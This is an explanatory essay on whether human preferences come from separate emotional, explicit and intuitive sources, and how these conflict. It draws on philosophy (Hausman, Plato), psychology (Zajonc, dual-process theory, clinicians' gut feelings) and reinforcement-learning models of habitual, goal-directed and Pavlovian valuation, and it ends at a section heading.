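# Emotional, explicit and intuitive sources of human preference, and how they conflict

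## What a preference is, and three places it can come from

A preference is an evaluation that ranks one option or state of affairs above another. Economists use preferences to predict behaviour, psychologists study how people form them, and many philosophers think that satisfying them is part of what makes a life go well. People evaluate the same option in at least three ways: by how it feels, by what they consciously judge about it, and by a quick sense of it that they cannot fully explain. These evaluations can conflict, although much of the work in these fields assumes that a person has only one ranking of the options.

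Suppose Ruth has three job offers. Offer A is a well-paid post in a distant city, offer B is a post near her family, and offer C is a job at a firm that a friend has just founded. Ruth compares salaries, rents and career prospects and ranks the offers A, B, C, with C last because new firms often fail. When she pictures herself in each job, B makes her feel warm, C is pleasant enough because of the friend, and A fills her with something close to dread, so her emotional ranking is B, C, A. She also has a persistent sense, formed within minutes of reading the offer letters, that C is the right move, A would do, and B would be a mistake, though she cannot say why. Her intuitive ranking is C, A, B.

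If somebody asks Ruth which job she prefers, it is not obvious what would make her answer true.

### What the word covers

In *Preferences, Comparative Evaluations, and Reasons*, the philosopher Hausman (2012) describes four main ways English speakers use "prefer". They may mean that someone enjoys one thing more than another, as a dog prefers ground beef to dry food. They may mean that someone judges one thing better, either in some respect or all things considered. They may mean that someone chooses one thing over another, as when a waiter asks whether a customer would prefer soup or salad. Finally, a "preference" in a hiring policy gives one group a better chance, which implies nothing about anyone's enjoyment or judgement and can be left aside here. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) defines preferences as subjective comparative evaluations. They are subjective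 because they belong to an agent, and comparative because they relate one item to another, whereas notions like "good" or "desired" apply to one item at a time.

On this definition, a choice is only evidence of a preference. Hausman (2023), in *Subjective total comparative evaluations*, borrows an example of two men who both eat at Pizza Bella Napoli. One likes it best, while the other would rather be at Pizza Vesuvio but wrongly believes it is closed. They make the same choice despite opposite preferences, and an observer who did not know their beliefs could not tell their preferences apart. People also have preferences about matters they never get to choose, such as who wins an election.

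What a person says is also imperfect evidence of what they prefer. In *Hedonistic vs. Preference Utilitarianism*, Tomasik (2006) points out that a speaker may be confused, misinformed, or trying to fit in. For this reason, many writers look to idealised preferences, meaning what the person would prefer with more information, experience and reflection. But Tomasik concedes that different ways of idealising preferences may give different answers.

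In *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?*, the economists Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012) measured how often people would choose the option they think is better for their own happiness or satisfaction with life. They asked 2,699 people about both in hypothetical scenarios. One scenario, close to Ruth's, offered a transfer either to a city full of friends, at 20% less than current pay, or to a city where the respondent knows nobody, at 10% more. Of 422 patients surveyed in a Denver doctor's waiting room, 84% gave matching answers to the two questions. Another 14% expected to be better off among friends but said they would take the money, and 2% did the opposite. Across all the scenarios, the two answers matched 83% of the time.

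Some respondents also said which option they would *want themselves* to choose, and in 28% of cases this differed from what they thought they would choose. Lapses of self-control may explain some of these differences. But when Benjamin and colleagues asked their student respondents whether any mismatches between happiness and choice had been mistakes, only 7% said yes. The choices were hypothetical, and a forecast of happiness is a considered judgement, so the study is not direct evidence of a feeling opposing a reason. It does show that respondents distinguish between what they would choose, what would make them happier and what they would want themselves to choose.

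Hausman proposes that preferences, at least as economists use the term, are *total* evaluations, which take in everything that bears on the choice except the person's beliefs and the limits on what she can do. Ruth's ranking of the jobs by salary alone would be a partial evaluation. Hausman adds that calling something an evaluation implies nothing about its source, stability or rationality, and that a total ranking may rest partly on whim. The definition therefore leaves open whether Ruth's total ranking comes from her sums, her dread or her hunch. Erik Angner argues in *What Preferences Really Are* (2018) that economics can do without an explicit definition. That may be right for economists who only want to predict purchases, but it is little help to someone in Ruth's position.

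A conflict between sources is different from a conflict between considerations, though the two are easy to confuse. Pay and distance from family are considerations. Ruth weighs both in her explicit judgement, and her feeling also responds to both in its own way. Each of her three rankings compares whole jobs, rather than pay or distance alone.

### Coherence, and what a utility function represents

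A preference is coherent when the ranking is complete, transitive and stable across ways of asking.

Preferences are complete if, for any two options, the person prefers one or is indifferent between them, so "I can't compare them" is not an allowed answer. People's preferences often have gaps, and these are often harmless. If Ruth knows she prefers A to every other option, she never needs to rank B against C. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes three kinds of gap. Some can be filled in exactly one way once the person learns more or thinks harder. Others could be filled in several ways, with nothing yet to determine which. Some may never be filled, as when a person has to say whether the death of one friend would be worse than the deaths of two acquaintances.

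Transitivity means that if a person ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, then she ranks A at least as high as C. The best-known argument for it is the money pump. A stamp collector prefers the red stamp to the blue, the blue to the green, and the green to the red, and will pay 10 cents for any swap she regards as an improvement. She starts with the red stamp and pays a dealer 10 cents to swap it for the green, another 10 cents to swap the green for the blue, and another 10 cents to swap the blue for the red. She now has her original stamp and 30 cents less, and the dealer can repeat the trades. The argument assumes that she will keep paying however much she has already lost, which a real collector would probably not do.

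Transitivity can also fail because a person cannot detect small differences, even if none of their sources of preference conflict. Suppose there are 1,000 cups of coffee in a row, each with one more grain of sugar than the last. A drinker who cannot taste the difference between neighbouring cups is indifferent between every adjacent pair, yet clearly prefers the unsweetened cup at one end to the syrup at the other.

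Stability combines two conditions from Hausman's list of the assumptions behind ordinary economic theory. The ranking should not shift during the period in question, and it should not depend on the context or on which other options are on offer. Some apparent violations disappear when the options are described better. A person who wants bread for breakfast when there is butter, and cereal when there is none, has a steady preference for bread *with butter*. But anyone who may redescribe the options without limit can explain away every inconsistency, and then the claim that a person's preferences are stable no longer rules anything out. A change in ranking counts against coherence when only the form of the question has changed, and nothing the person cares about. Preference reversals, in which two ways of asking yield opposite rankings, are the standard example.

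Hausman does not think anybody fully meets these conditions, because a complete and transitive ranking of all the complicated alternatives people face would be a remarkable intellectual feat. The conditions are idealisations that work tolerably well for small, familiar sets of options, such as a shortlist of cars.

When a ranking does meet them, a utility function can represent it by assigning a number to each option so that the preferred option always gets the higher number. For Ruth's explicit ranking, the numbers could be 3 for A, 2 for B and 1 for C, or they could be 900, 20 and 1. Both sets record only the order of the offers, so the second set doesn't mean that A is 45 times as good as B.

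To record how *much* she prefers one offer to another, decision theorists use lotteries, a method that Frank Ramsey devised in the 1920s and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern developed in 1944. Set A at 1 and C at 0. Now suppose that, judging explicitly, Ruth is indifferent between having B for certain and taking a gamble with a 70% chance of A and a 30% chance of C. The utility of B is then the average value of that gamble:

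u(B) = 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7

The sizes of the differences are now meaningful, and the step from C to B is bigger than the step from B to A. The zero point and the size of the unit are still arbitrary, as they are on a thermometer. The method also needs further assumptions about how she ranks gambles.

These numbers do not measure pleasure, although "utility" used to mean roughly an amount of pleasure. Earlier economists assumed that people seek pleasure, and derived preferences from how much of it each option would yield. Around the start of the twentieth century, Vilfredo Pareto objected that nobody could measure those amounts accurately, and economists came to treat the ranking as basic and the numbers as a way of writing it down. Utility in this modern sense is not something people want or accumulate. Hausman observes that a person who consistently sought out pain could satisfy the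 conditions as well as anybody else.

Ruth's emotional, explicit and intuitive rankings of the jobs are each complete and transitive, so each has a utility function. Whether she has a coherent preference over the jobs still depends on whether the three rankings can be combined into one.

### Three sources

The explicit source, also called deliberation, is conscious judgement whose reasons the person can state. Ruth reaches her verdict by comparing the offers point by point, and a friend could check the comparison. New information changes her verdict directly. If the rent in the distant city turns out to be double what she thought, A may drop a place in her ranking within a minute. But a consideration she never thought to list has no effect on the result.

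Emotional preferences come from felt attraction, aversion, pleasure or distress. Ruth can report that the thought of A makes her stomach sink, and roughly how badly. She may know the cause, perhaps a lonely year after an earlier move. But she did not reason her way to this feeling, and a higher salary may not change it. A good weekend in the distant city might, as might a quarrel with her sister or a night's sleep.

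The intuitive source produces evaluations quickly and without stated reasons, from learned patterns or rules of thumb, and it need not involve strong feeling. *Diagnosing intuition*, a philosophical paper on medical judgement, discusses a doctor who took a telephone call about a three-year-old with diarrhoea who was "behaving strangely". The doctor broke off morning surgery, went at once, and found meningococcal meningitis. Two vague symptoms could hardly justify that response, but the doctor knew the family well, and may have noticed a change in the mother's voice, or known that she would not ring over something minor, without ever putting this into words. Someone in this position can report their judgement and how sure they feel, but any reasons they give afterwards may be guesswork. Experience usually changes intuition much more than argument does, especially when the person finds out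 how earlier cases ended.

Emotion and intuition are worth separating because they can favor different options for the same person at the same moment. Many psychologists group them together, however. *The Neuroscience of Preferences* (McClure and Riis, 2009) divides the influences on preference into intuition and deliberation, and puts emotional reactions under intuition along with rules of thumb that are largely perceptual or cognitive. This grouping has some merit, since both kinds of response are fast, and family doctors' gut feelings about patients often come with bodily sensations, as *How patients in general practice voice and value their gut feelings* notes. Awareness doesn't provide a clean boundary either. *Intuitive decisions on the fringes of consciousness* (Price and Norman, 2008) argues that it is unclear how the usual distinction between intuitive and deliberate thinking maps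 onto the one between non-conscious and conscious processes.

### Three everyday conflicts

A feeling can conflict with an explicit judgement. Suppose a man has to travel 600 miles. He knows that driving is far more dangerous per mile than flying on a commercial airline, but he is terrified of flying, so he drives. Rereading the statistics doesn't reduce his fear, because he never doubted them. Two hours of terror is a real drawback of flying, and he ought to count it in his explicit judgement, so the fear isn't simply an error. But he can't consistently give safety as his reason for driving.

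Intuition can conflict with explicit judgement when an expert's checklist shows no problem but the expert still thinks something is wrong. The doubt is about a fact, but it becomes a preference when the expert has to act and would rather investigate further than send the patient home. *Clinicians' gut feeling about serious infections in children* (Van den Bruel, Thompson and colleagues, 2012) reports such cases from Flanders. For each sick child, doctors recorded their clinical impression, based on history, observation and examination, and whether they had a gut feeling that something was wrong, even if they were unsure why. They judged 3,369 children not to be seriously ill, but six of these were later admitted to hospital with a serious infection. Doctors had a gut feeling that something was wrong in two of those six cases and in 44 of the other 3,363. The feeling was about 25 times as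 common among the seriously ill children as among the rest (33% against 1.3%).

That ratio rests on only two cases, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 7.9 to 82. A later English study of 8,394 children with coughs and respiratory infections, *What gives rise to clinician gut feeling, its influence on management decisions*, found that after adjusting for other factors, gut feeling was not associated with whether a child came back to the doctor in a worse state. Gut feeling may mostly reflect signs that a careful doctor could have written down. The Flemish data fit that explanation fairly well. Each extra year of experience lowered the odds of a gut feeling separate from the clinical assessment by about 5%. Van den Bruel and colleagues suggest that senior doctors have gradually absorbed the triggers into their explicit reasoning, which would mean that the same knowledge can move from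 an intuitive source to an explicit one.

A doctor who cannot put a doubt into words may drop it. *A Reflective Verbalization Strategy to Trigger Alternative Diagnostic Hypotheses* describes a physician who diagnosed infectious enteritis in a 30-year-old man with fever, vomiting and diarrhoea. The physician felt that something was off but could not say what, and discharged him. The man later lost consciousness and came back with toxic shock syndrome. Doctors remember such cases better than those where the doubt was unfounded.

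Feeling can also conflict with intuition without any deliberation. A poker player has just lost a large pot to an opponent's lucky last card. In the next hand the same opponent makes a big bet, and the player is angry and badly wants to call (match the bet and see the other hand). But after playing thousands of hands, he also senses that he is beaten. Something about the size of the bet and the way the hand has gone is familiar, though he has calculated nothing and couldn't explain why. Both responses are quick and come without an argument, so a theory that recognised only fast and slow thinking would classify both as fast.

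Ruth can accept only one of her offers, and accounts of preference differ over what she would be settling if she did. She may have separate sources of preference, each arriving at a value in its own way. She may instead have a single ranking that mood, haste and the wording of the question distort into three different ones. Or she may have had no ranking until somebody asked. If the sources are separate, it is still unclear whether any defensible rule could combine A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B into one order and, if none can, which of the three should count as her preference.

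## The case for separate sources

Ruth may have three different rankings of the jobs because her feelings, reasoning and hunches are separate sources of preference, each producing its own evaluation independently. But the disagreement alone does not show that the sources are separate, because a mind with a single source of preference can also hold opposed considerations.

### Plato's argument from conflict

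The best-known ancient argument for separate sources is in Book IV of Plato's *Republic* (translated by Paul Shorey in *Plato in Twelve Volumes*, 1930). Socrates, the main speaker, asks whether people learn with one part of themselves, get angry with another and desire food and sex with a third, or do all of these with the whole soul. He starts from the principle that the same thing cannot do or undergo opposites in the same respect, in relation to the same thing, at the same time. Apparent exceptions involve different parts or respects. A man who stands still while moving his hands is at rest in one part and in motion in another. A top spinning on one spot is at rest with respect to its axis and in motion with respect to its circumference.

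Socrates then treats wanting something and rejecting it as opposites. Thirsty people sometimes refuse to drink, presumably because they have worked out that drinking would be bad for them. They want the drink and reject it at the same time, so by the principle they must do so with different parts of the soul. Socrates calls these parts reason, which calculates, and appetite, which thirsts.

Socrates adds a third part of the soul, spirit, to account for anger and shame. Leontius noticed corpses at the place of execution outside Athens and wanted to look at them, but the wish disgusted him. He covered his head for a while, then gave in, ran up to the bodies and told his eyes to take their fill. Since Leontius was angry with his own appetite, Socrates concludes that anger and appetite are different. Anger also differs from reason, because small children are full of anger long before they can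 reason.

Alasdair MacIntyre objected that a person can have both desires even if she cannot satisfy both. Ruth cannot have both the high salary and a home near her family, but she can want both without having two parts. Comparing desires to pushes and pulls does not help Plato. Barry and Nally point out in *Two Kinds of Mental Conflict in Republic IV* that equal and opposite forces can act on one simple body, which stays where it is without contradiction.

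Barry and Nally try to rescue the argument by treating a desire as a disposition to act. Someone who wants to drink will drink if he can, other things being equal, and someone who wants not to drink will refrain if he can. If a soul without parts had both desires and the opportunity to do either, it would have to do both, which is impossible. Critics can object that a stronger desire may block a weaker one. Barry and Nally answer that other things *are* equal in a soul without parts. This nearly assumes the conclusion, since the critic claims that one undivided mind can hold two desires of different strengths.

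The principle would also give Plato too many parts of the soul. A dish can attract a hungry man by its smell and repel him by its colour, and both reactions seem to belong to appetite. Singpurwalla, in *The Tripartite Theory of Motivation in Plato's Republic*, replies that Socrates means a conflict between different *kinds* of desire. Some desires simply strike a person, while others come from assessing whether those impulses are worth acting on. An impulse sometimes persists after the person decides against it.

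Persistence is better evidence of separate sources than conflict is. In Book X, Socrates describes a straight stick that looks bent in water and still looks bent after someone has measured it. Ruth's explicit verdict, by contrast, does not persist once new information changes her mind. If she rejects a desire and still feels it, the desire must depend on something her reasoning does not fully control. Socrates' remark about children also supports separateness, because it describes one source working without another.

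The separation is only partial, even for Plato. Socrates criticises a man who restrains his appetites by force when he could have tamed them with argument, so appetites must respond to argument to some extent. Plato's three parts also don't match Ruth's three sources. Reason is close to the explicit source, but appetite and spirit are both largely emotional, and Plato has no separate part for the practised hunch of a doctor or a poker player.

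### Liking without recognition

In *Feeling and Thinking* (1980), the social psychologist Zajonc argued that feelings come from a separate and partly independent system, and that people can like or fear something before they know what it is. Most psychologists had assumed that a person has a feeling about an object only after identifying it and weighing its features. Zajonc also suspected that "I decided in favor of X" often means no more than "I liked X", with the reasons collected afterwards. He limited his claim to the simple feelings behind approach and avoidance, leaving out anger, guilt and shame, so it would cover Ruth's dread of offer A but not Leontius's disgust with himself.

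In the main experiment behind this claim, Kunst-Wilson and Zajonc (1980, *Affective Discrimination of Stimuli that cannot be Recognized*) showed 24 people ten meaningless shapes (irregular black octagons) five times each, for a thousandth of a second at a time. The participants then saw ten pairs, each with one old octagon and one new one, for a full second per pair. They said which of the two they liked better and which they thought they had seen before. They identified the old shape 48% of the time, about what guessing would produce, but preferred it 60% of the time. When they felt sure they recognised a shape, they were right only 45% of the time.

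Psychologists had generally supposed that people grow to like familiar things because they get to know them better. In this experiment, participants came to prefer the shapes they had seen before, apparently without knowing them any better. They must still have registered something about the shapes to favour the old ones, so the result shows only that liking can occur without conscious recognition. The experiment also doesn't show that feeling is faster than recognition, since participants took 2.76 seconds on average to say which shape they liked and 2.97 seconds to say which they had seen, a difference too small to be statistically significant.

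The experiment does not separate emotion from intuition either. A mild preference for one octagon over another that the person can't explain fits the definition of an intuitive evaluation at least as well as that of an emotional one. A later paper, *Affect, Cognition, and Awareness* (Murphy and Zajonc, 1993), bears more directly on emotion. It tested whether a prime, meaning something shown beforehand, would change people's judgements of an unfamiliar stimulus. Among primes shown extremely briefly, only those with emotional content had a significant effect.

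### Two systems, or more

Dual-process theories extend this division to thinking in general. In the 1990s the psychologist Seymour Epstein proposed that people have an experiential system, which learns from vivid or repeated experience, and a rational system, which works by conscious inference. *Beyond the Surface* (Hochman, 2024) lists this pair with several similar ones and uses the neutral names System 1 and System 2 for all of them. System 1 produces an answer quickly and without effort, and the person cannot see how the answer was reached. System 2 is slow and effortful. A person can use it to accept, adjust or override the quick answer, although the final answer often stays close to it.

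Steven Sloman's test for two systems is whether people can feel drawn to two contradictory answers at once, even if they act on only one. A standard example is the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which arrowheads make two equal lines look unequal, even after the viewer has measured them. Like Plato's stick that looks bent in water, the illusion shows that measuring something does not change how it looks, but this is far from showing that two systems cover everything people think and want.

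Other researchers try to interfere with only one of the systems. Hochman describes a study in which participants judged real and fake news headlines twice, first under time pressure and mental load and then without either. They believed more of the fake headlines the first time. Hochman cautions that being asked again may have prompted them to doubt their first answers.

*Emotion and reasoning in human decision-making*, by the neuroscientist Rolls (2019), offers a reason why separate systems might favour different choices. An old emotional route guides people towards rewards that their genes have made attractive, such as food, warmth, social reputation and children. A newer reasoning route lets them plan in "if ... then" steps and put off a reward to get a better one. Someone can use it to decide against having children and devote herself to music, even though this doesn't help pass on her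 genes. If Rolls is right, we should expect feeling and reasoning to conflict even when both are working properly. However, the evolutionary explanation is hard to test, and a person's reasoning may also start from goals that came from her emotions.

Rolls counts rules of thumb, such as being especially wary of losses, as part of the emotional route, and McClure and Riis likewise group even unemotional rules of thumb with emotional reactions. Two systems begin to look like too few here, because attributing both the poker player's anger and his sense that he is beaten to System 1 does not explain why they favour opposite actions, or which he is likely to follow.

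*From dual systems to dual function* (Herrmann-Pillath, 2019) describes a scheme by Colin Camerer and colleagues that uses four categories instead of two. It classifies a process as automatic or controlled and, separately, as affective or cognitive. Ruth's comparison of salaries is controlled and cognitive. Her hunch about C is automatic and cognitive, and a sudden sinking feeling at the thought of A is automatic and affective. Controlled, affective processes are less familiar, but Ruth did something like this when she deliberately pictured herself in each job to find out how it would feel. Her emotional ranking therefore depended partly on an exercise she chose to do.

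In *From intuition to analysis*, Weber and Lindemann distinguish deciding with the head, with the heart and "by the book", or by following a rule. These resemble explicit, emotional and intuitive sources, but following a rule differs from having an intuition. If Ruth rejected C because her mother had taught her never to work for a friend, she could state the rule even if she had never asked whether it was a good one.

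Weber and Lindemann also think that expert intuition can arise in two ways. An expert may repeat conscious reasoning until it becomes automatic, or may build up associations that were never conscious. In 2014, Jean Pretz and colleagues published a questionnaire that measures *inferential* intuition, which began as analysis, separately from *affective* intuition, which rests on emotional reactions. Ruth's dread would itself count as a kind of intuition under their definitions.

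The division into emotional, explicit and intuitive sources combines distinctions that different researchers have drawn for different purposes, and it has no single recognised author. It is worth keeping to the extent that the three sources vary independently.

### Wanting without liking

Some of the strongest evidence that evaluations can vary independently comes from experiments that change one and leave another unchanged. The neuroscientist Kent Berridge has spent decades separating wanting something (being drawn towards it) from liking it (enjoying it when one has it). Rats lick their lips when they taste sugar and gape when they taste something bitter, so researchers can estimate how much a rat likes a taste without testing whether it seeks out more.

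In a study published in 1998, Berridge and Terry Robinson destroyed nearly all the dopamine, a chemical messenger, in the reward areas of rats' brains. The rats stopped feeding themselves but reacted to sugar on the tongue just as before. In a later study, mice with a mutation that raised their dopamine levels ran more directly to a sweet reward than ordinary mice did, but showed no greater pleasure when they tasted it. Changing dopamine therefore altered wanting but not liking. Liking is harder to change by itself, since opioid drugs that strengthen the reaction to sweetness usually make animals eat more as well.

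Berridge separates both of these from cognitive desire, which is a conscious wish for an outcome the person expects to be good. People with addictions sometimes crave a drug they no longer enjoy and have sincerely decided to give up. They want it only in the sense that cues such as a familiar street corner draw them towards it.

These results suggest that wanting and liking are separate parts of the emotional source, although facial reactions in rats are an indirect measure of pleasure and in ordinary life people mostly want what they like. Herrmann-Pillath observes that wanting and liking each occur in both impulsive and reflective processes, so the two distinctions are not the same. Ruth could feel drawn to B and yet not enjoy life there, and her warm feeling now may be a better guide to whether she will accept the job than to whether she will be happy in it.

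### What people report about their own decisions

Researchers cannot manipulate human brains as freely, so they often ask people how they decided. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2026), in *The Decision Process Scale (DPS)*, asked this about realistic moral dilemmas. In one, a surgeon has a single donor heart and must choose between the older patient who is next on the waiting list and a younger patient with a better chance of survival. Respondents rated, from 0 to 100, how much they had relied on intuition, deliberation, rules and consequences, with three questions on each. The five samples contained 297, 299, 300, 380 and 399 people, though not every sample answered all twelve questions.

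If intuition and deliberation were opposite ends of one scale, people who reported more of one would report less of the other. A statistical model built on that assumption fitted the first sample very poorly. In the last sample, the correlation between the two was 0.02, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.10 to 0.15. The 380 people who answered all the questions gave these correlations:

| | Consequences | Deliberation | Rules |
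|---|---|---|---|
| **Deliberation** | 0.68 | | |
| **Rules** | −0.50 | −0.03 | |
| **Intuition** | 0.37 | 0.11 | −0.31 |

Cheung and colleagues describe reliance on rules and reliance on consequences as independent dimensions, but a correlation of −0.50 means the two are distinguishable but still related. Respondents also reported less intuition when they relied more on rules, whereas an early dual-process account of morality held that people follow rules such as "do not kill" because of quick emotional reactions.

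Cheung and colleagues used the four measures and two existing questionnaires on moral views to predict people's choices. Only the measures of rules and consequences made a significant difference. How much a person had deliberated or relied on intuition did not detectably improve the predictions.

The most awkward detail for the three-source view is how intuition was measured. Cheung and colleagues began with separate questions about intuition and emotion, because respondents might regard them as different things. The answers correlated closely enough that the final measure combines questions about intuition, emotions and gut feeling. The scale therefore supports a distinction between deliberation and all quick processes, but not a further split between emotion and intuition. That may be because the two seldom diverge in moral dilemmas, or because people looking back on a decision cannot tell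 them apart. Self-reports are a weak test of processes that people, by definition, cannot observe well.

### Whether "system" is only a label

Critics of dual-process theory say that the features it assigns to each system do not reliably occur together. System 1 is supposed to be fast, automatic, unconscious and often emotional, but a process can have only some of these features. Herrmann-Pillath notes that reflection can reach a conclusion before an impulsive action has begun, and that people can have quick intuitive preferences for logically valid conclusions.

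Hochman gives the example of the recognition heuristic, the rule of thumb of choosing whichever option one has heard of. Some theorists assign it to System 2, as part of a reasoning ability that evolved late, but it works through familiarity, which is supposed to be typical of System 1. Researchers also tend to assume that deliberation weighs features against each other, while intuition relies on a single decisive feature. Hochman argues that both ways of choosing occur in both systems.

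If these features do not always occur together, saying that System 1 made Ruth prefer C explains little. Plato's theory has a similar problem. Singpurwalla reports the objection that if reason, spirit and appetite are like small people, each with its own aims and calculations, then each could have inner conflicts too. Explaining those conflicts would require further parts, and so on without end. She suggests that the parts are sources of judgement. A person sometimes judges by reasoning and sometimes by how things appear, and can judge the same object in both ways.

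Herrmann-Pillath defends a similar modern division, using the work of the vision researcher David Marr. Marr distinguished the task a process performs, the procedure it uses, and the physical machinery that carries out the procedure. An abacus and an electronic calculator can both add, although they share no parts. On this view, "fast" and "slow" describe what a situation requires, and several different brain mechanisms might meet either requirement. An animal that meets a predator needs a fast response, while one with time to spare may do better with a slow response that takes in more information. The fact that nobody has found a brain region devoted to hunches would therefore not count against the intuitive source.

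This reply works, but it supports a weaker claim. Two functions can share both machinery and a valuation, as two departments of a company can work from the same accounts. To show that Ruth's sources involve separate valuations, someone would have to specify how each source calculates an option's value, then find cases where the calculations give different results. Learning researchers have done this most precisely, by distinguishing Pavlovian, habitual and goal-directed valuation.

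## Three ways of learning what an action is worth

Pavlovian, habitual and goal-directed valuation require an animal to store different things, so different kinds of new information can change the values. Pavlovian valuation attaches values to cues, such as the smell of food, that trigger built-in responses such as approach or retreat. A typical human example is clearing a plate because the food is there. Habitual valuation values an action by how rewarding it has been before, and a typical example is having coffee every morning. Goal-directed valuation works out an action's value at the time of choice, from its likely result and how much that result matters now, as people typically do when picking a film to see. Neuroeconomists, who study how brains compute value, treat this division as a working hypothesis. They disagree about how many systems there are, and the systems probably share some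 parts of the brain.

### The calculations

A habitual value is a running average of past rewards, with recent ones counting for more. Each time the action earns something, the stored value moves part of the way towards the latest reward:

Q ← Q + η(r − Q)

Q is the stored value of the action, r is the reward it has just earned, and η, the learning rate, is a number between 0 and 1. The difference r − Q is the prediction error, which is positive when the reward is higher than expected and negative when it is lower. If Q is 10, r is 12 and η is 0.1, Q rises to 10.2. O’Doherty, Cockburn and Pauli’s *Learning, Reward, and Decision Making* reviews evidence that short bursts of activity in dopamine neurons track this error. Looking up a stored number takes almost no time, but the number doesn't record what the reward was or why it was worth having, so a habitual value will be wrong for a while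 after circumstances change.

The goal-directed value of an action a is a sum over its possible outcomes:

V(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

P(o | a) is the probability of outcome o if the animal takes action a, and U(o) is how much that outcome is worth to it now. If pressing a lever delivers food worth 10 on 70% of presses, and otherwise nothing, pressing it has a value of 7. To calculate this, the animal has to store a map of what leads to what. If the map is wrong, the value will be wrong. Long plans take a lot of calculation, since three options at each of ten steps give 59,049 possible routes.

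Computer scientists call this second method model-based, because it uses a model of the environment, and call the running average model-free. In 2005 Nathaniel Daw, Yael Niv and Peter Dayan proposed that the two algorithms describe goal-directed and habitual control in animals. They suggested that whichever system has the less uncertain estimate controls behaviour. On this account, habits take over with practice because stored values become more reliable.

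Pavlovian learning has a similar formula. Ding (2025), in *Core Reinforcement Learning Computations Underlying Distinct Behavioral Strategies*, applies it to Pavlov's dog, which hears a sound before each meal:

V(sound) ← V(sound) + α(R − V(sound))

R is the value of the food and α is again a learning rate. The formula contains no action, because the food arrives whatever the dog does. Values can also pass from one cue to another. Suppose the sound already has a value of 10, and a light starts to come on just before it. With α at 0.1, the first pairing raises the light's value from 0 to 1. The dog will eventually salivate at the light even if food has never accompanied it.

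To connect cues with choices, modellers often add a bonus to any action that brings the animal closer to an attractive cue:

W(approach) = Q(approach) + π × V(cue)

W is the total strength of the tendency to approach, and π sets how much the cue matters. When the cue predicts something bad, V(cue) is negative and the bonus becomes a penalty. Approaching good things and retreating from bad ones is usually sensible, so the bonus saves an animal from relearning this in every new place. It does harm only where the animal needs to do the opposite.

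The psychologist Wayne Hershberger created such a place for chicks in 1986. A food cup moved in the same direction as the chick but twice as fast, so it receded when the chick ran towards it and caught up when the chick ran away. The chicks could eat only by running away, but they kept chasing the cup even after extensive training. The formula can produce this result even if a chick has learned the right values for both actions. Suppose running away has a stored value of 10, chasing has a stored value of 0, and the sight of food is worth 10 to a hungry chick. If π is 1.2, chasing scores 0 + 1.2 × 10 = 12, which is more than the 10 for running away. The real chicks may not have learned the right values, because an animal that hardly ever runs away has little chance to find out that it works.

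### Changing what the food is worth

Goal-directed and habitual values agree as long as nothing changes, so researchers separate them by changing the worth of the outcome. Suppose a rat has learned that pressing a lever always earns food worth 10, which makes both values 10. An experimenter then lets the rat eat until it is full and puts it back with the lever. U(food) is now 0, so the goal-directed value of pressing drops to 0 before the rat presses the lever again.

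The habitual value is still 10, because the rat didn't get its meal by pressing the lever. The value falls only when the rat presses and gets food it no longer wants. With η at 0.1, each of these worthless outcomes lowers the value by a tenth, to 9 after one, 8.1 after two and about 4.8 after seven. It takes 22 to bring the value below 1.

This is a better test for separate sources than Plato's thirsty man, because the two calculations give different values for the same action at the same moment and predict different behaviour in advance.

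O'Doherty and colleagues describe experiments of this kind in which rats learned to press a lever for one food and pull a chain for another. The experimenters then made one food repellent by pairing it with illness. Some rats cut back on the action that had earned that food, as goal-directed valuation predicts. Anthony Dickinson and colleagues found in 1983 that after very long training, rats kept performing an action even though its outcome had lost its value.

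A rat that keeps pressing the lever after a large meal may still be planning, but badly. Collins and Cockburn (2020), in *Beyond dichotomies in reinforcement learning*, point out that a planner has to identify its goal, search its model for a route and then carry out the plan. A failure at any of these steps can look like habit. A rat can also seem to be planning when it isn't. If it has pressed the lever both when hungry and when full, it could store a separate value for each condition and stop pressing after a large meal without planning.

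Pavlovian values can also change before an animal has any new experience of the outcome. In an experiment published in 2013, Mike Robinson and Kent Berridge put a metal lever into rats' cages and then squirted water several times saltier than the sea into the rats' mouths. The rats learned to shrink away from the lever. The researchers then gave them drugs that produced a strong appetite for salt, a state the rats had never been in before. The next time the lever appeared, the rats ran up to it, sniffed it and nibbled it, although they had not tasted salt since getting the drugs.

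Under the Pavlovian formula above, the lever's value should have stayed negative until the rats tasted the salt again and found it good. O'Doherty and colleagues also conclude that purely habitual Pavlovian learning cannot explain such immediate changes. The rats must have remembered that this lever went with salt, and their bodily state then changed how much they valued it. So an attraction can depend on at least a simple model of the world, even when the response is as basic as running up to a lever and biting it.

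### The two-step task

Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011), in *Model-based influences on humans’ choices and striatal prediction errors*, devised the standard way of measuring habitual and goal-directed valuation in people. In each of 201 rounds, 17 volunteers chose between two Tibetan characters, which meant nothing to them. Each character led to one pair of further options 70% of the time and to another pair 30% of the time. The volunteers then chose an option from that pair and either won money or didn't. The chances of winning drifted throughout, so the volunteers had to keep learning.

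The informative rounds are those in which the less likely thing happens. Suppose character L usually leads to the pink pair and character R to the blue pair. A volunteer chooses L, lands on the blue pair by chance, and wins. Habitual valuation raises the value of L, because choosing L ended in a reward. A planner would conclude that the blue pair is now more promising and that R is the better way to reach it. If the best blue option pays out 80% of the time and the best pink option 40%, the goal-directed values are:

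V(L) = 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.52

V(R) = 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.68

A habitual chooser therefore tends to repeat L, and a planner tends to switch to R. After a win by the usual route, both would repeat their choice.

The volunteers did some of each. They were more likely to repeat a character after a win, but this depended on whether they had reached the win by the common or the rare route. Daw and colleagues also fitted a model in which each person acts on a weighted average of the two values:

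Q(total) = w × Q(goal-directed) + (1 − w) × Q(habitual)

The median w was 0.39, so habitual values had more weight, and the middle half of the volunteers had a w between 0.29 and 0.59. This mixture fitted the choices better than either method alone.

The volunteers did the task in a brain scanner, and the scans are harder to reconcile with two separate systems. Activity in the ventral striatum, a reward area that receives many dopamine signals, reflected both kinds of valuation, in proportions that matched people's choices. Daw and colleagues had expected it to reflect only the habitual prediction error, and they concluded that the two kinds of valuation are more integrated than most theories assumed. The weighted average also suggests this, since averaging the two values makes sense only if they are on one scale.

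### Muddled models

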